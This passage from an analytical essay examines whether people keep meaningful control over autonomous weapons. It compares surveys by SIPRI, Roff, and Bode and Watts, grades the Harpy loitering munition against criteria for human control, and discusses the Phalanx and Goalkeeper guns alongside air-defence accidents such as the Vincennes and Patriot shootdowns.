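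Yes-or-no coding lets researchers compare hundreds of weapons, but it omits much of what matters for human control. A "yes" for homing does not show whether a pilot chose the target or the missile's seeker found it. Two weapons could have the same score for self-direction but leave their operators with very different decisions. The scores are also hard to check, because Conn does not explain how Roff weighted the variables within each index, and Bode and Watts report that the dataset no longer appears to be available from the university.

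Roff did not offer the indices as a measure of human control. She worked on that subject separately with Richard Moyes of Article 36, and Conn describes no attempt to apply their conditions to the 284 weapons. Roff also argued that, because people will always make the decision to use these weapons, talk of keeping a human "in the loop" can make it easy to ignore the difficulties that autonomy creates.

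### Bode and Watts's catalogues

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, two scholars of international politics, described fewer weapons in more detail. Their 2023 study, published in collaboration with Article 36, covers 24 loitering munitions from companies in ten countries. At least 16 states have acquired one or more of them.

Bode and Watts wanted their sample to include loitering munitions from both established producers, such as Israel and the United States, and newer ones, such as Turkey and Poland, as well as munitions that armed forces had used in combat. They also kept some that never entered service, including the cancelled British Fire Shadow, because these show where designers were heading. They left out use by non-state groups. They also left out Iran's Shahed-136, because they had too little information about its autonomy and doubted that it was a loitering munition, since analysts describe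 it as flying to preloaded coordinates. Because they chose the munitions deliberately, the proportions in their sample may not hold for loitering munitions in general.

*Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2023) describes each munition without scoring it. It covers autonomous attack, human control over targeting and autonomous flight separately, so a reader can see, for example, that a munition flies itself but needs an operator's approval to strike. An overall autonomy score could hide that difference. The catalogue also gives each munition's range, endurance, warhead and targets, with "No Data Available" where Watts and Bode found nothing. They warn that their entries are indicative and that a munition may have functions its users never switch on.

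All 24 munitions appear to have some automated or autonomous navigation. Most manufacturers advertise a human in the loop, and according to sources, most of the munitions let the operator call off a strike. At least eight appear to have software that recognises targets or objects.

The catalogue sorts the munitions by their main target into three that attack radars, eight that attack armoured vehicles and 13 that attack people or unarmoured vehicles. The accompanying report lists the Polish Warmate with the anti-armour munitions instead, which would change the last two figures to nine and 12. The classification is rough because several munitions can carry different warheads. Either way, 21 of the 24 mainly attack something other than radars, which the Harpy was originally built to destroy. Fourteen of the 24 can carry a fragmentation warhead for use against people.

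These eight munitions and SIPRI's four were chosen by different criteria, and no munition is on both lists, so the figures don't show that the number of autonomous loitering munitions doubled. SIPRI counted those that could complete an attack by themselves, as the Harpy can. Bode and Watts counted those with software that recognises targets or objects, even if an operator must still approve the strike. Their eight include the two Switchblade models, although the smaller one could not have met SIPRI's 30-minute rule.

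The surveys also differ on what counts as one weapon. SIPRI counts Harpy and Harpy NG separately, whereas Watts and Bode treat Harpy NG as a variant of Harpy, which would reduce SIPRI's four munitions to three.

Watts and Bode had already surveyed air defences in *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (2021). The catalogue gives a total of 28 systems, although its table of contents lists 27. At least 60 states have operated these systems, which include Phalanx and Goalkeeper. That figure is consistent with SIPRI's 89 states because the catalogue covers only a selection of systems.

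The air defence entries include a system's response time and the number of targets it can track or engage at once. An assessor needs this information to judge whether a supervisor could realistically stop a mistaken attack, but it is sometimes missing, as for the Russian AK-630M naval gun.

### The campaigners' examples

*Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (Kayser, 2022) describes ten systems that could inform the debate. Kayser wrote it for the peace organisation PAX and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. According to PAX, the ten show how new systems vary in capabilities, scale, operating environment and country of origin.

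Stop Killer Robots contrasts these newer weapons with older sensor-triggered ones, which were mostly defensive, often stayed in one place with operators nearby, and had fixed target profiles. Four of Kayser's ten systems are loitering munitions: Drone40, Kargu-2, KUB-BLA and Mini-Harpy. The others include an uncrewed ground vehicle and Agile Condor, an embedded computer that is not a weapon in the usual sense. Including it makes most sense under the broader definition that CSIS proposes.

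According to Bode and Watts, Kayser's study highlights a trend towards loitering munitions that operate for longer, over larger areas and against more kinds of target. Its examples illustrate that trend well, but they cannot show how common it is because Kayser picked them to show increasing autonomy.

Kayser's paper was an early publication of Automated Decision Research, the monitoring and research team that Stop Killer Robots created in 2021. The team also tracks weapons that exist or that developers have announced. It looks for features that "might be informative to considerations around autonomy", a looser criterion than SIPRI's or Roff's. Listing a weapon gives a reason to examine it, but doesn't establish that it is autonomous or that people lack control over it.

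### Which surveys judged human control?

SIPRI and Roff measured autonomy, and the campaigners collected examples of it. Boulanin and Verbruggen described the usual human role for each class of weapon, but they had too little information about rules of engagement to compare air defences in detail. They did not grade the weapons, but they expected most states and civil society experts to find most existing systems unproblematic. They suggested that diplomats work out why, and in what circumstances that would change.

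Bode and Watts argue that automated and autonomous targeting already appears to have reduced the quality of the control and judgement that people can exercise over particular attacks. They think control may be becoming more nominal than meaningful. They want states to preserve direct human assessment of each targeting decision in real time, and to ban the use of autonomous weapons against people. Their conclusions concern a trend across loitering munitions, and they do not grade each of the 24.

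The catalogue alone gives this verdict limited support, since manufacturers say that an operator must approve the target for most of these munitions. Bode and Watts also draw on the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. Their argument is most convincing for munitions whose sensors can trigger an attack without approval, because a longer flight over a larger area makes it harder to foresee what they will hit. If an operator inspects and approves each target, greater range does not by itself weaken control. Control then depends on the quality of that approval, and Bode and Watts acknowledge that open sources contain little information about it.

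The surveys are therefore more useful for some of the six questions than for others.

| Question | What the surveys can contribute |
|---|---|
| Does a person fix the target type? | Watts and Bode list the types of target that each munition can attack |
| Are there limits on area and duration? | They give maximum range and endurance, but not the limits a commander sets for an attack |
| Does the user know what is likely to be there? | Very little, because the answer depends on the particular attack |
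| Does the user understand how the weapon reacts? | Very little, and Bode and Watts ask states to publish more about operators' training |
| Can someone stop it in time? | The catalogues record advertised abort functions and, for some air defences, response times |
| Is someone answerable? | Almost nothing, because this depends on the chain of command |

The counts are also old for such a fast-changing field. Roff's dataset dates from 2016 and SIPRI's from 2017, while Watts and Bode last checked their sources on loitering munitions in January 2023. Repeating SIPRI's survey under the same rules would not bring it fully up to date, because an attack drone that stays in the air for less than half an hour would not count as a loitering munition, even if its software could find and strike a target by itself.

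## How do different assessors grade the Harpy?

The Harpy is a standard example of an autonomous weapon that armed forces already own. Assessors mostly agree on how it works and what to call it, but they disagree on how much of the attack its users decide. Few have said outright whether users decide enough.

### How the Harpy finds a radar

According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, Israel developed the Harpy after its 1982 war in Lebanon, where Israeli forces had great success combining anti-radiation missiles with decoy drones against enemy air defences. Air-defence radars are hard to target because their crews can move them or switch them off. A commander may know that a district contains several radars without knowing where any of them is.

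Before launch, the Harpy's users load a library of signals from known hostile radars. The weapon flies to its area by a programmed route or satellite navigation, then attacks a radar whose emissions match the library. Nobody has to confirm the attack. Watts and Bode record in their catalogue that if the radar goes silent before impact, the Harpy breaks off and resumes circling.

The Harpy automatically breaks off its attack when the enemy operator switches off the radar. This gives the attacker no extra control, because nobody else can trigger the break-off. If an ambulance pulls up beside a radar that is still transmitting, the attack continues, since the seeker detects only radio signals.

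### The Harop, Harpy NG and Mini Harpy

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) makes three related weapons that are easy to confuse with the Harpy, and all three can keep an operator involved.

The Harop carries cameras and a two-way data link. Bode and Watts describe how its operator can redirect it in flight, inspect a target on video, and approve or call off the attack. The cameras also widen the choice of targets, because the operator can pick out almost any object on the screen, while the Harpy can home only on radar emitters. In April 2016 Azerbaijan used Harops against six Armenian targets in Nagorno-Karabakh, one of them a bus full of volunteers. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that Azerbaijani forces apparently kept an operator in the loop. Those forces therefore had more control over each attack than Harpy users would have had.

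The Harpy NG ("next generation") appeared in 2016. It flies for longer than the original and detects a wider range of radar frequencies. If it cannot find its main target, it can attack a secondary one or ditch in a place its users have chosen.

The Mini Harpy, which IAI unveiled in 2019, has cameras and a seeker that detects radars. The seeker can point a camera at a radar it has detected so that the operator can look before approving an attack. IAI advertises an operator mode and a fully autonomous one. Watts and Bode cite a report that the autonomous mode is for targets that emit signals and that an operator guides attacks on anything else. IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025), a sales brochure, does not mention this restriction and advertises automatic search and engagement of "stationary and moving targets of all types". If that is literally true, the Mini Harpy can attack many more kinds of object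 without an operator than the original Harpy can.

The name "Harpy" may refer to different versions of the weapon. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*, a 2021 commentary by the journalist Kelsey Atherton, puts the Harpy's search time at two and a half hours. Watts and Bode put it at nine hours, the figure Boulanin and Verbruggen give for the Harpy NG. Palladyne AI's *HARPY*, a product page from a company that also markets the weapon, gives up to nine hours. The figures probably differ because the manufacturer, IAI, now sells the newer version under the old name. IAI files its 2025 brochure as "HARPY NG", but the text uses only "HARPY".

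An assessor who combines one version's endurance with another's lack of an operator mode may be grading a weapon that doesn't exist. The original Harpy has also changed. According to Bode and Watts, IAI developed a data link for it in the early 2000s so that people could designate targets remotely. It is unclear how many Harpys in service have one.

### What assessors call it

Boulanin and Verbruggen say the original Harpy operates "in complete autonomy", which describes what the weapon does after launch and is not a grade.

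Paul Scharre, who proposed the CNAS standard for human control with Horowitz, also treats the Harpy as a true autonomous weapon. In his 2018 book *Army of None*, which Bode and Watts quote, he explains that the person launching it decides to destroy any enemy radar within a general area and period, while the Harpy selects the particular radar. A well-trained Harpy crew that knew the area could still meet the CNAS standard, because the standard does not require a veto after launch.

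Brookings applies Scharre's definition of a fully autonomous weapon to loitering munitions in general. This is too broad, since the operators of most loitering munitions can call off a strike. Bode and Watts distinguish the Harpy, which they write is "often described as an AWS" (autonomous weapon system), from the many newer munitions in which a person, rather than a sensor reading, triggers the use of force.

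Bode and Watts also cite the ICRC's point that nobody outside the armed forces seems to know whether weapons such as the Harpy have operated autonomously in the field. This caveat is important for the versions that offer a choice of modes, but less so for the original Harpy, which Boulanin and Verbruggen say has only an autonomous mode.

IAI's brochure *HARPY* (2025) describes a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system", but it is an advertisement to air forces, not a statement of Israeli government policy. The campaigners at Automated Decision Research list the Harpy without grading it, and Roff's survey apparently left it out.

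Sari examines most closely whether the Harpy selects its targets, and concludes that it does, because it searches for candidates, checks whether they belong to the category its users have set, and commits to attacking one. He therefore rejects the comparison with a mine, which doesn't search for targets and explodes only when somebody sets it off. Brookings had drawn that comparison by describing anti-radar loitering munitions as a kind of airborne mine. It is still useful for judging control, because users of either weapon have to consider bystanders before they know when or where it will explode.

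### The six questions applied to the Harpy

The Harpy does best on the criterion that a person fixes the target type. People decide that hostile air-defence radars are a lawful kind of target, choose the signals that identify them and set how closely a detected signal must match. The profile is narrow because it covers one kind of equipment and relies on a signal that the equipment must emit to work. Most assessors would be satisfied with this, but Amoroso and Tamburrini would object that nobody has chosen the individual radar.

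A person also sets the area, and the weapon's endurance caps the duration. Whether these limits are tight enough depends on the mission. A Harpy might circle over a small uninhabited island or search a whole province for hours. Article 36, quoted by Bode and Watts, argues that a larger area and a longer period of independent operation both make a weapon less predictable and so reduce human control. The same weapon therefore deserves a different grade for each mission.

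The Harpy's weakest point is its users' knowledge of what is likely to be near the target. IAI advertises that they can launch it without prior intelligence on the target's location, and users who do not know where a radar is cannot know what is next to it. They can compensate only by knowing the whole area. The radar's exact position matters much less if, for example, they send the Harpy over a stretch of desert with no civilians in it.

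Users should find it fairly easy to understand how the Harpy reacts, because it looks for listed signals and attacks one that matches. Bode and Watts found references to artificial intelligence for only two of the 24 loitering munitions they studied, the Lancet-3 and the Kargu-2, so the Harpy does not appear to use software that learns its targets from examples. But a user who knows exactly how the Harpy responds to a listed signal can still have little idea where it will encounter one.

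Nobody can stop the original Harpy after launch in the version that Boulanin and Verbruggen describe, so it fails outright on whether a human can halt an attack. The Mini Harpy would do better in its operator mode, since IAI says that the operator can halt an attack at any stage.

On accountability, an armed force can name the people who approved the Harpy's signal library, drew its search area and ordered the launch. Horowitz and Scharre's test is harder to meet because it also requires the person who made the decision to have had enough information, which for a Harpy user depends on how well they knew the area.

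These answers can support either a pass or a fail. The case for a pass relies mainly on the target. A hostile air-defence radar is a military objective by nature because it is inherently military equipment. A truck or a bridge becomes a lawful target only through its location, purpose or use, so someone has to judge the circumstances. For a radar, people can make most of that judgement in advance. Bode and Watts, following the ICRC, want states to limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, and the Harpy appears to meet that condition.

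The ICRC's proposed bans would not clearly cover the Harpy. According to Sari, the ICRC proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The Harpy targets radars, although people may be operating them. Whether users can predict its effects well enough will depend on where it flies and for how long.

The case for failing the Harpy is that it cannot detect civilians beside a lawful target, that nobody can intervene after launch, and that it may search for hours before it strikes. Bode and Watts want a real-time assessment of each target, which the original Harpy does not allow. They would also keep loitering munitions that work as autonomous weapons out of populated areas.

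Most of these objections apply to other weapons too. Crews do not normally expect to recall an ordinary anti-radiation missile, and its seeker also homes in on emissions without detecting who is nearby. The Harpy differs from such a missile mainly in how long and how widely it can search.

### A Harpy compared with an ordinary anti-radiation missile

The American High-Speed Anti-Radiation Missile (HARM) attacks the same kind of target as the Harpy. Brookings gives figures for both, so readers can compare how much could change after each is launched.

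| | HARM | Harpy | Harpy compared with HARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available after launch | About 4.5 minutes | 2.5 hours | About 33 times as long |
| Distance it can travel | About 55 miles | More than 300 miles | More than 5 times as far |
| Distance a car covers in that time at 30 mph | 2.25 miles | 75 miles | About 33 times as far |

The last row is calculated from the times in the first. To be sure that no civilian car will arrive beside the radar before a HARM hits it, a commander would need to know about cars within 2.25 miles of the radar if the missile flew for its full 4.5 minutes. That is an area of about 16 square miles. For a Harpy that struck at the end of its search, the distance would be 75 miles and the area about 17,700 square miles, roughly 1,100 times as large. The area grows faster than the time because it depends on the square of the distance. If the nine-hour figure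 is right for the current version, the distance becomes 270 miles.

No commander could monitor traffic on that scale. Few of those cars would be heading for the radar, so the calculation overstates the danger, but it does show how quickly a check made at launch can go out of date. The HARM's users also have an advantage the table leaves out. They usually know which radar they are attacking, so they can find out what surrounds it, whereas the Harpy's users may not know where to centre the circle.

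These figures are maximums, and a commander can set lower limits. If the mission allowed only ten minutes of flight, a car could cover 5 miles in that time, and the area to check would shrink to about 79 square miles. That is still about five times the HARM's figure, but a commander might be able to check it if the area were thinly populated.

The difference between the Harpy and the HARM also depends on how people use the HARM. In Sari's account, a HARM fired at a chosen radar uses its seeker only to hit that radar more accurately, so it does not select a target. But if users widen such a missile's settings so that it can attack any target of a given class within a search area, Sari thinks it starts to resemble the Harpy. A short flight would still limit how much the situation on the ground could change, but the users would no longer have chosen the radar.

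### Who verifies the target?

Sari divides the legal duty to verify a target into four tasks:

- gathering information about the object
- judging how reliable that information is
- deciding whether the object is legally a military objective
- confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that the earlier findings describe, which he calls individuation

Harpy users complete only one of the four tasks themselves, the legal decision. Before launch, they decide that hostile air-defence radars are military objectives and how certain a match has to be. The weapon does all or part of each of the other three tasks. It detects emissions, compares them with the library to the required level of confidence and selects a particular radar.

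Even so, Sari thinks the Harpy's own role is modest and places it at "the conservative end of the automation range". The Harpy recognises a target by the same hostile emission that puts the target in the lawful category, so little interpretation is needed. It also strikes as soon as it has confirmed the match, so it does not have to keep track of the right target for long.

He contrasts this with a hypothetical mission modelled on the SPICE-250, a guided munition made by the Israeli company Rafael. In his example, the munition searches an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns, recognises them by visual features it has learned, ranks those it finds and tracks the one it selects until impact. Appearance is a less direct sign of military status than a radar's signal, so the munition can more easily misidentify a target.

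Sari's argument about the Harpy is convincing as long as its library of radar signals suits the area where it is used. A signal may identify the model of a radar but not its owner. If a neutral neighbour operates the same model as the enemy, a match does not show that the radar is hostile, and the users have to choose an area that excludes the neighbour's radars. The decisions people make before launch would then matter more than Sari's description of the match suggests.

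The rule of proportionality forbids attacks that can be expected to cause excessive civilian harm compared with the military advantage. Sari argues that nobody can apply this rule until there is a specific target, because the likely harm depends on the target's location and surroundings. When the weapon selects the target, the rule therefore can't be applied until after launch.

He sees three ways to comply. The weapon can send information to a person who makes the assessment, make the assessment itself, or break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians. He considers current AI incapable of the judgement that the second option needs. According to public descriptions, the original Harpy cannot use the other two either, because it has no operator in the loop and its seeker detects only radar signals. This narrow sensor keeps the Harpy's part in verification small, but it also prevents the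 weapon from detecting anything that matters for proportionality.

As Sari describes the ICRC's position, the user must assess whether every possible strike would be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole period, when activating the weapon. A Harpy user could perhaps do this for an empty desert, but it would be close to impossible over a region with towns and several radars whose locations are unknown. Daniele Amoroso, in a 2020 book that Sari cites, is stricter about loitering. He accepts a proportionality calculation made at the planning stage only for autonomous weapons that do not loiter and that carry out deliberate, pre-planned missions.

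Sari objects that there is not yet a specific object to assess. This is a sound reading of the duty, but it may make little difference to where an air force could send a Harpy. Both positions seem to allow its use where no plausible strike would harm civilians, and both make it hard to justify anywhere else. They differ mainly on whether, in the first case, the person has verified the target or the person and the machine have done so together.

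### What armed forces have decided

Several armed forces have accepted the Harpy by buying it. Watts and Bode list Israel, China, India, South Korea and Turkey as users. Their purchases show that they considered the weapon worth having, but do not show what limits they place on its area or search time.

The combat record does not show how the Harpy behaves when it chooses a radar by itself. In its October 2025 brochure, IAI claims "unmatched mission success in combat" but names no war, date or target. The well-documented attacks in Nagorno-Karabakh involved the Harop, not the Harpy.

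The United States worked on a similar loitering munition, the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), from 1990 to 2007, but abandoned it before it got beyond research and development. LOCAAS would have found and attacked targets by itself. Boulanin and Verbruggen write that the US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to have a weapon it could not control at all times. Germany and the United Kingdom also cancelled loitering munitions with a fully autonomous mode. Boulanin and Verbruggen name the controversy over autonomous targeting as a key reason for these cancellations, along with technical problems and cost.

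The end of LOCAAS is suggestive but not strong evidence that the US Air Force found this degree of control too low, because the Air Force's motive is only reported and can't be neatly separated from financial and engineering reasons. The reported objection is also too broad to be the whole explanation, since the United States uses the HARM missile, which it does not control at all times after launch either. If autonomy did help to end LOCAAS, the Air Force was probably worried about a weapon that would keep searching for a target after its crew could no longer intervene.

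## Do people control Phalanx and Goalkeeper once they are switched to automatic?

Unlike the users of an original Harpy, a ship's crew can switch off a Phalanx or a Goalkeeper at any moment. But navies bought these guns to shoot down missiles that are seconds from the ship, so the crew may have no time to use the switch.

### What the Phalanx checks before it fires

Boulanin and Verbruggen list three checks that the Phalanx makes on an object its radar has detected:

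- Is the object coming closer?
- Will it hit the ship or base if it stays on its predicted path?
- Is its speed between a set minimum and a set maximum?

The Phalanx fires only at objects that meet all three conditions. Its crew can change the speed limits by hand. If several objects qualify, close-in weapons generally attack whichever poses the most imminent threat.

The target profile is narrow, since few things other than missiles fly straight at a warship at missile speed. But the checks measure only movement, not what the object is or who owns it. Larger missile defences often have an identification, friend or foe (IFF) system, which sends out a signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. Boulanin and Verbruggen note that IFF is uncommon on close-in weapons and can only confirm friends. An aircraft that doesn't answer could be hostile, an airliner, or a friendly aircraft with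 broken equipment.

A friendly aircraft flying towards the ship at the wrong speed could therefore fit the profile. The crew has to prevent this beforehand by keeping friendly aircraft away from the gun or keeping the gun out of automatic mode.

### Who switches it to automatic, and what a supervisor can do

Air defences with an automatic mode generally also have a manual one, in which an operator must approve each launch. In automatic mode, the operator can only watch and abort. The commander decides when to activate the weapon.

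Boulanin and Verbruggen assume that close-in weapons normally run in automatic mode because they are a ship's last line of defence, but they could not confirm this because navies publish little about their rules of engagement. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) quotes a 2014 British government statement to the House of Lords that a human must authorise weapons release even with Phalanx. If a crew uses the automatic mode, this authorisation can hardly mean more than the decision to switch it on.

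The naval Phalanx can defend a ship against fast attack boats as well as missiles. The land-based version attacks only incoming projectiles, and Boulanin and Verbruggen think this is mainly because a weapon on land is more likely to hit the wrong target or harm bystanders. The American C-RAM system, which includes the land-based version, also fires rounds that self-destruct if they miss.

These restrictions seem to have worked. Brian Hall, an official from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the ICRC's 2016 meeting that C-RAM had shot down missiles and mortar rounds in hundreds of attacks since 2005. A speaker said nobody had reported any collateral damage in 11 years. This is good evidence that C-RAM rarely harms bystanders, though it comes from the system's owner. It is weaker evidence about supervision, because it does not show how often an operator had to stop a mistaken shot, or whether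 any operator succeeded.

### How many seconds does a supervisor have?

Bode and Watts put the range at which close-in weapons detect and engage targets at around 15 kilometres. They report that Goalkeeper and several similar weapons take about six seconds from detecting a target to firing at it in automatic mode. The fastest threats they mention are hypersonic missiles, which can fly faster than Mach 5 (five times the speed of sound, or about 1.7 kilometres per second).

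The time an object takes to reach the ship is its distance divided by its speed. A Mach 5 missile, travelling at about 1.7 kilometres per second, therefore covers 15 kilometres in about 8.8 seconds. The table also includes an object at the speed of sound and an aircraft at 450 knots.

| Approaching object | Speed | Time to cover 15 km | Time left after a six-second response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft at 450 knots | 0.23 km per second | 65 seconds | 59 seconds |
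| Missile at the speed of sound | 0.34 km per second | 44 seconds | 38 seconds |
| Missile at Mach 5 | 1.7 km per second | 8.8 seconds | 2.8 seconds |

The last column gives the longest time an operator in manual mode could spend approving a shot. The real limit is shorter, because the shells also need time to reach the missile. Nobody can make a considered decision about a Mach 5 missile in less than three seconds, which is the military case for an automatic mode.

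In automatic mode, a supervisor has to stop a mistaken shot before the gun fires. If the gun fires as soon as it can, the supervisor has about six seconds to notice the object, realise that it is the wrong target and abort, however slowly the object is moving. A friendly aircraft at 450 knots would take more than a minute to arrive, so automatic mode removes most of the time in which somebody might have recognised it.

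These numbers are only a guide. The 15-kilometre figure covers both missile and gun systems, and guns may have a much shorter range. Bode and Watts do not include Phalanx among the weapons with a six-second response. A gun that waits for its target to come closer would also give the supervisor more time to think.

The right to override gives a supervisor very little control over a single shot, unless they already expect a mistake, but more control over how long the gun stays in automatic mode. They can switch it off when a helicopter is due back, or after a first mistaken burst. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) describes the override on larger air defences in much the same way, and notes that a quick return to human control matters most when friendly aircraft are in the defended airspace.

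### Why many assessors accept these weapons

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (now Stop Killer Robots), one of the strongest critics of autonomous weapons, said in 2020 that Phalanx and Iron Dome seemed to be under meaningful human control. It gave three reasons: they work within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, they target munitions and not people, and a human can override them. Bode and Watts quote this answer from the campaign's list of frequently asked questions about the treaty it wanted.

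Amoroso and Tamburrini also accept such weapons, as do Horowitz and Scharre. All these assessors give great weight to the gun's fixed position on a crewed ship or base. The crew knows what it is defending, and the gun does not leave to search for targets.

The US Department of Defense applies similar reasoning in its rules. Some supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases do not need senior approval if they target objects and not people. This exemption does not establish that a supervisor can catch a weapon's mistakes, and the department's general requirement for appropriate human judgement still applies.

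The United States has been less willing to accept autonomous weapons that search for targets. According to CNAS, defence leaders never fielded LOCAAS, a loitering munition, because they feared unintended attacks, especially if it searched a larger area or for longer. A close-in gun avoids much of that risk because it stays with its crew and attacks only what approaches.

A weapon can meet the condition that it targets objects and still kill people. Defense Daily's *Navy’s Phalanx Cited In U.N. Report Critical Of Autonomous Targeting* describes the Phalanx as designed to fire automatically on surface threats as well as missiles. If a ship's crew used it that way against a fast attack boat, it would select an object as its target but very probably kill the people on board.

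In 2023 a House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems asked Verity Coyle, a campaigner at Amnesty International, about existing defences such as the Royal Navy's Phalanx. According to UK Defence Journal, she replied, "If it is targeting humans, yes", meaning that a ban should then cover it. Her "yes" does not apply to a Phalanx that shoots at missiles. Whether it applies to one that shoots at a crewed boat depends on whether "targeting humans" means recognising human bodies or attacking anything with people inside.

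Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, was more cautious in 2013, when he called for a moratorium on lethal autonomous robots. Defense Daily reported that his paper cited the Phalanx as a system that needed more scrutiny because it can fire automatically on perceived threats, but a call for scrutiny leaves open whether people control the system in that mode.

### The case that control has become meaningless

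Bode and Watts think defenders of these weapons have focused too much on the limits on the weapon and too little on the person supervising it. They combined a catalogue of how each air defence system's automated functions have changed over time with a close study of five failures. They treat the response times and target numbers in the catalogue as rough indicators of human control. The failures involved four larger systems: Aegis, Buk, Tor-M1 and Patriot.

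"Meaning-less Human Control", a 2021 report on air defence systems, calls human control "meaningless" in two senses. First, operators cannot deliberate about a particular attack because the weapon is too fast and too complex. Second, control has come to mean less over the years as each upgrade automates a little more of the work. The operator's remaining job looks small but is impossibly hard, because they must watch a machine that is usually right and step in at the moment it is wrong.

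Much of this argument rests on research into how people work with automation. Bode and Watts draw on John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who spent years studying Patriot. He found that people who only monitor a system lose track of the situation and may no longer understand how the machine reaches its conclusions. Since 1987, US law has required an "affirmative human decision" before ballistic missile defences use lethal force, but it has never defined the phrase. Hawley writes that meeting this requirement may in practice take little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

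Bode and Watts argue that this arrangement has become normal without open debate, and that it could lower the standard in a future treaty. They want a treaty to require that operators understand how the weapon chooses targets, understand the situation around them, and can question the machine's choice and abort an attack.

A Phalanx crew could probably meet the requirement to understand the weapon, because the weapon's three checks are simple. A crew that knows what is flying nearby might also understand the situation. The requirement to question the machine's choice is the hardest to meet, because six seconds leaves little time to do so. Taken literally, the proposal would therefore seem to rule out the automatic mode for the attacks that mode was designed to stop. If so, a navy would have to accept a greater risk of losing ships.

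The evidence for a steady decline in control is mixed. A Dutch naval website reported that an upgraded Goalkeeper detects and switches between targets faster, partly because of new algorithms, which fits a decline. But Bode and Watts also quote the maker of the French Crotale air defence system as saying that a new infrared camera lets operators see whether an object is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone. That upgrade gives operators a better basis for a decision, but it helps only if they have time to look.

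### Which accidents were human and which automatic?

Bode and Watts's case rests mainly on the five failures, none of which involved a close-in gun, but Phalanx has also had accidents. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the US battleship Missouri released radar-reflecting chaff to decoy an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, the Jarrett, was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff. Four rounds hit the Missouri but killed nobody. This was mainly a failure of the automatic system, because the gun targeted harmless chaff, though people had chosen to use automatic mode with a friendly ship in the line of fire.

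In June 1996 the Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target. Both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators found that an officer had given the order to fire while the aircraft was still within the gun's reach, which allowed the gun to attack the wrong object.

The worst of the five failures Bode and Watts studied had very different causes. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 while fighting Iranian gunboats, killing all 290 people on board the airliner. Commanders had received more freedom to fire after an Iraqi aircraft hit another American ship, the Stark, a year earlier and killed 37 sailors.

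The Vincennes carried Aegis, a system that combines radars, computers and weapons. Aegis correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew told the captain it was descending towards them. The Pentagon's investigation, which Bode and Watts quote, found that Aegis had "performed as designed" and that the stress of combat had probably played a significant part. The captain had about four minutes from the first radar contact to the decision to fire.

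Aegis did contribute to the confusion. It had automatically changed the number that identified the airliner on the crew's screens, and the old number had passed to an American aircraft that was landing on a carrier. The captain did not know this. Another US warship, the Sides, had the same radar data but no Aegis, and its captain decided not to fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter. A correct judgement was therefore possible, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of Aegis because the Sides was not in the gun battle.

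Bode and Watts and CNAS draw almost opposite lessons from the disaster. Bode and Watts see it as showing how hard it is for people to work with a complex automated system. CNAS attributes it to commanders having too much to think about, and suggests that better automation might have prevented it by combining the data for them. Both explanations fit the facts. Better displays could help a crew that has four minutes, but would be much less help to a supervisor who has six seconds.

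Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado in March 2003 and an American F-18 on 2 April, killing three aircrew in all. In both cases, the machine made an error before the operators acted. The software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. According to the British inquiry, the classification criteria were based on the many such missiles available worldwide, not the threat known to exist in Iraq. The Tornado also failed to answer the IFF (identification friend or foe) signal. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and launched as they had been trained to do, reacting quickly and trusting the system.

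Before the failures, IFF had performed poorly in many training exercises, according to a US Defense Science Board task force. The army had also grown so confident in Patriot's automatic mode that it had cut its crews' training. A 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision to fire on the Tornado. Patriot had 11 engagements in the campaign, including the two shootdowns. The army then required Patriot crews to get permission from the air force before firing. According to Hawley, this "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for crews to ask.

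In Bode and Watts's two remaining cases, a Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, and an Iranian Tor-M1 shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020. Nobody has established publicly which mode either system was in. Bode and Watts think the Tor-M1 was probably in manual mode, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software would not have misidentified it.

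| Accident | What the machine got wrong | What people got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Missouri, 1991 (Phalanx) | It fired at chaff | They left it in automatic mode with a friendly ship in the line of fire |
| Yugiri, 1996 (Phalanx) | It attacked the towing aircraft | An officer ordered it to fire too early |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 (Aegis) | It reassigned the track number, but showed the climb correctly | They misread the display and fired |
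| Tornado, 2003 (Patriot) | It classified the aircraft as a missile | They trusted the classification and launched |
| Flight 17, 2014 (Buk) | Unclear, though older versions may have struggled to identify airliners | They probably took the airliner for a military transport |
| Flight 752, 2020 (Tor-M1) | Unclear | An operator reportedly took the airliner for a cruise missile |

The accidents support part of Bode and Watts's argument. They show that a human decision to fire is a weak safeguard when the person is frightened, rushed or relying on a wrong identification of the target. The crew of the Vincennes had four minutes to decide and the Patriot crew had one, and both decided wrongly, so it would be rash to rely on a supervisor who has six seconds.

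The cases Bode and Watts chose are limited evidence that automation has made human control meaningless generally. Something had gone badly wrong in each, so they cannot show how often supervision works. In the two best documented, the Vincennes and the Tornado, a crew decided to launch. The main danger with an automatic Phalanx is that nobody approves the individual shot. Its safety depends on the target speed limits, what is flying nearby and when the crew switches it on. The Missouri accident shows that people can get those decisions wrong too.

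### A test: weapons that react in milliseconds

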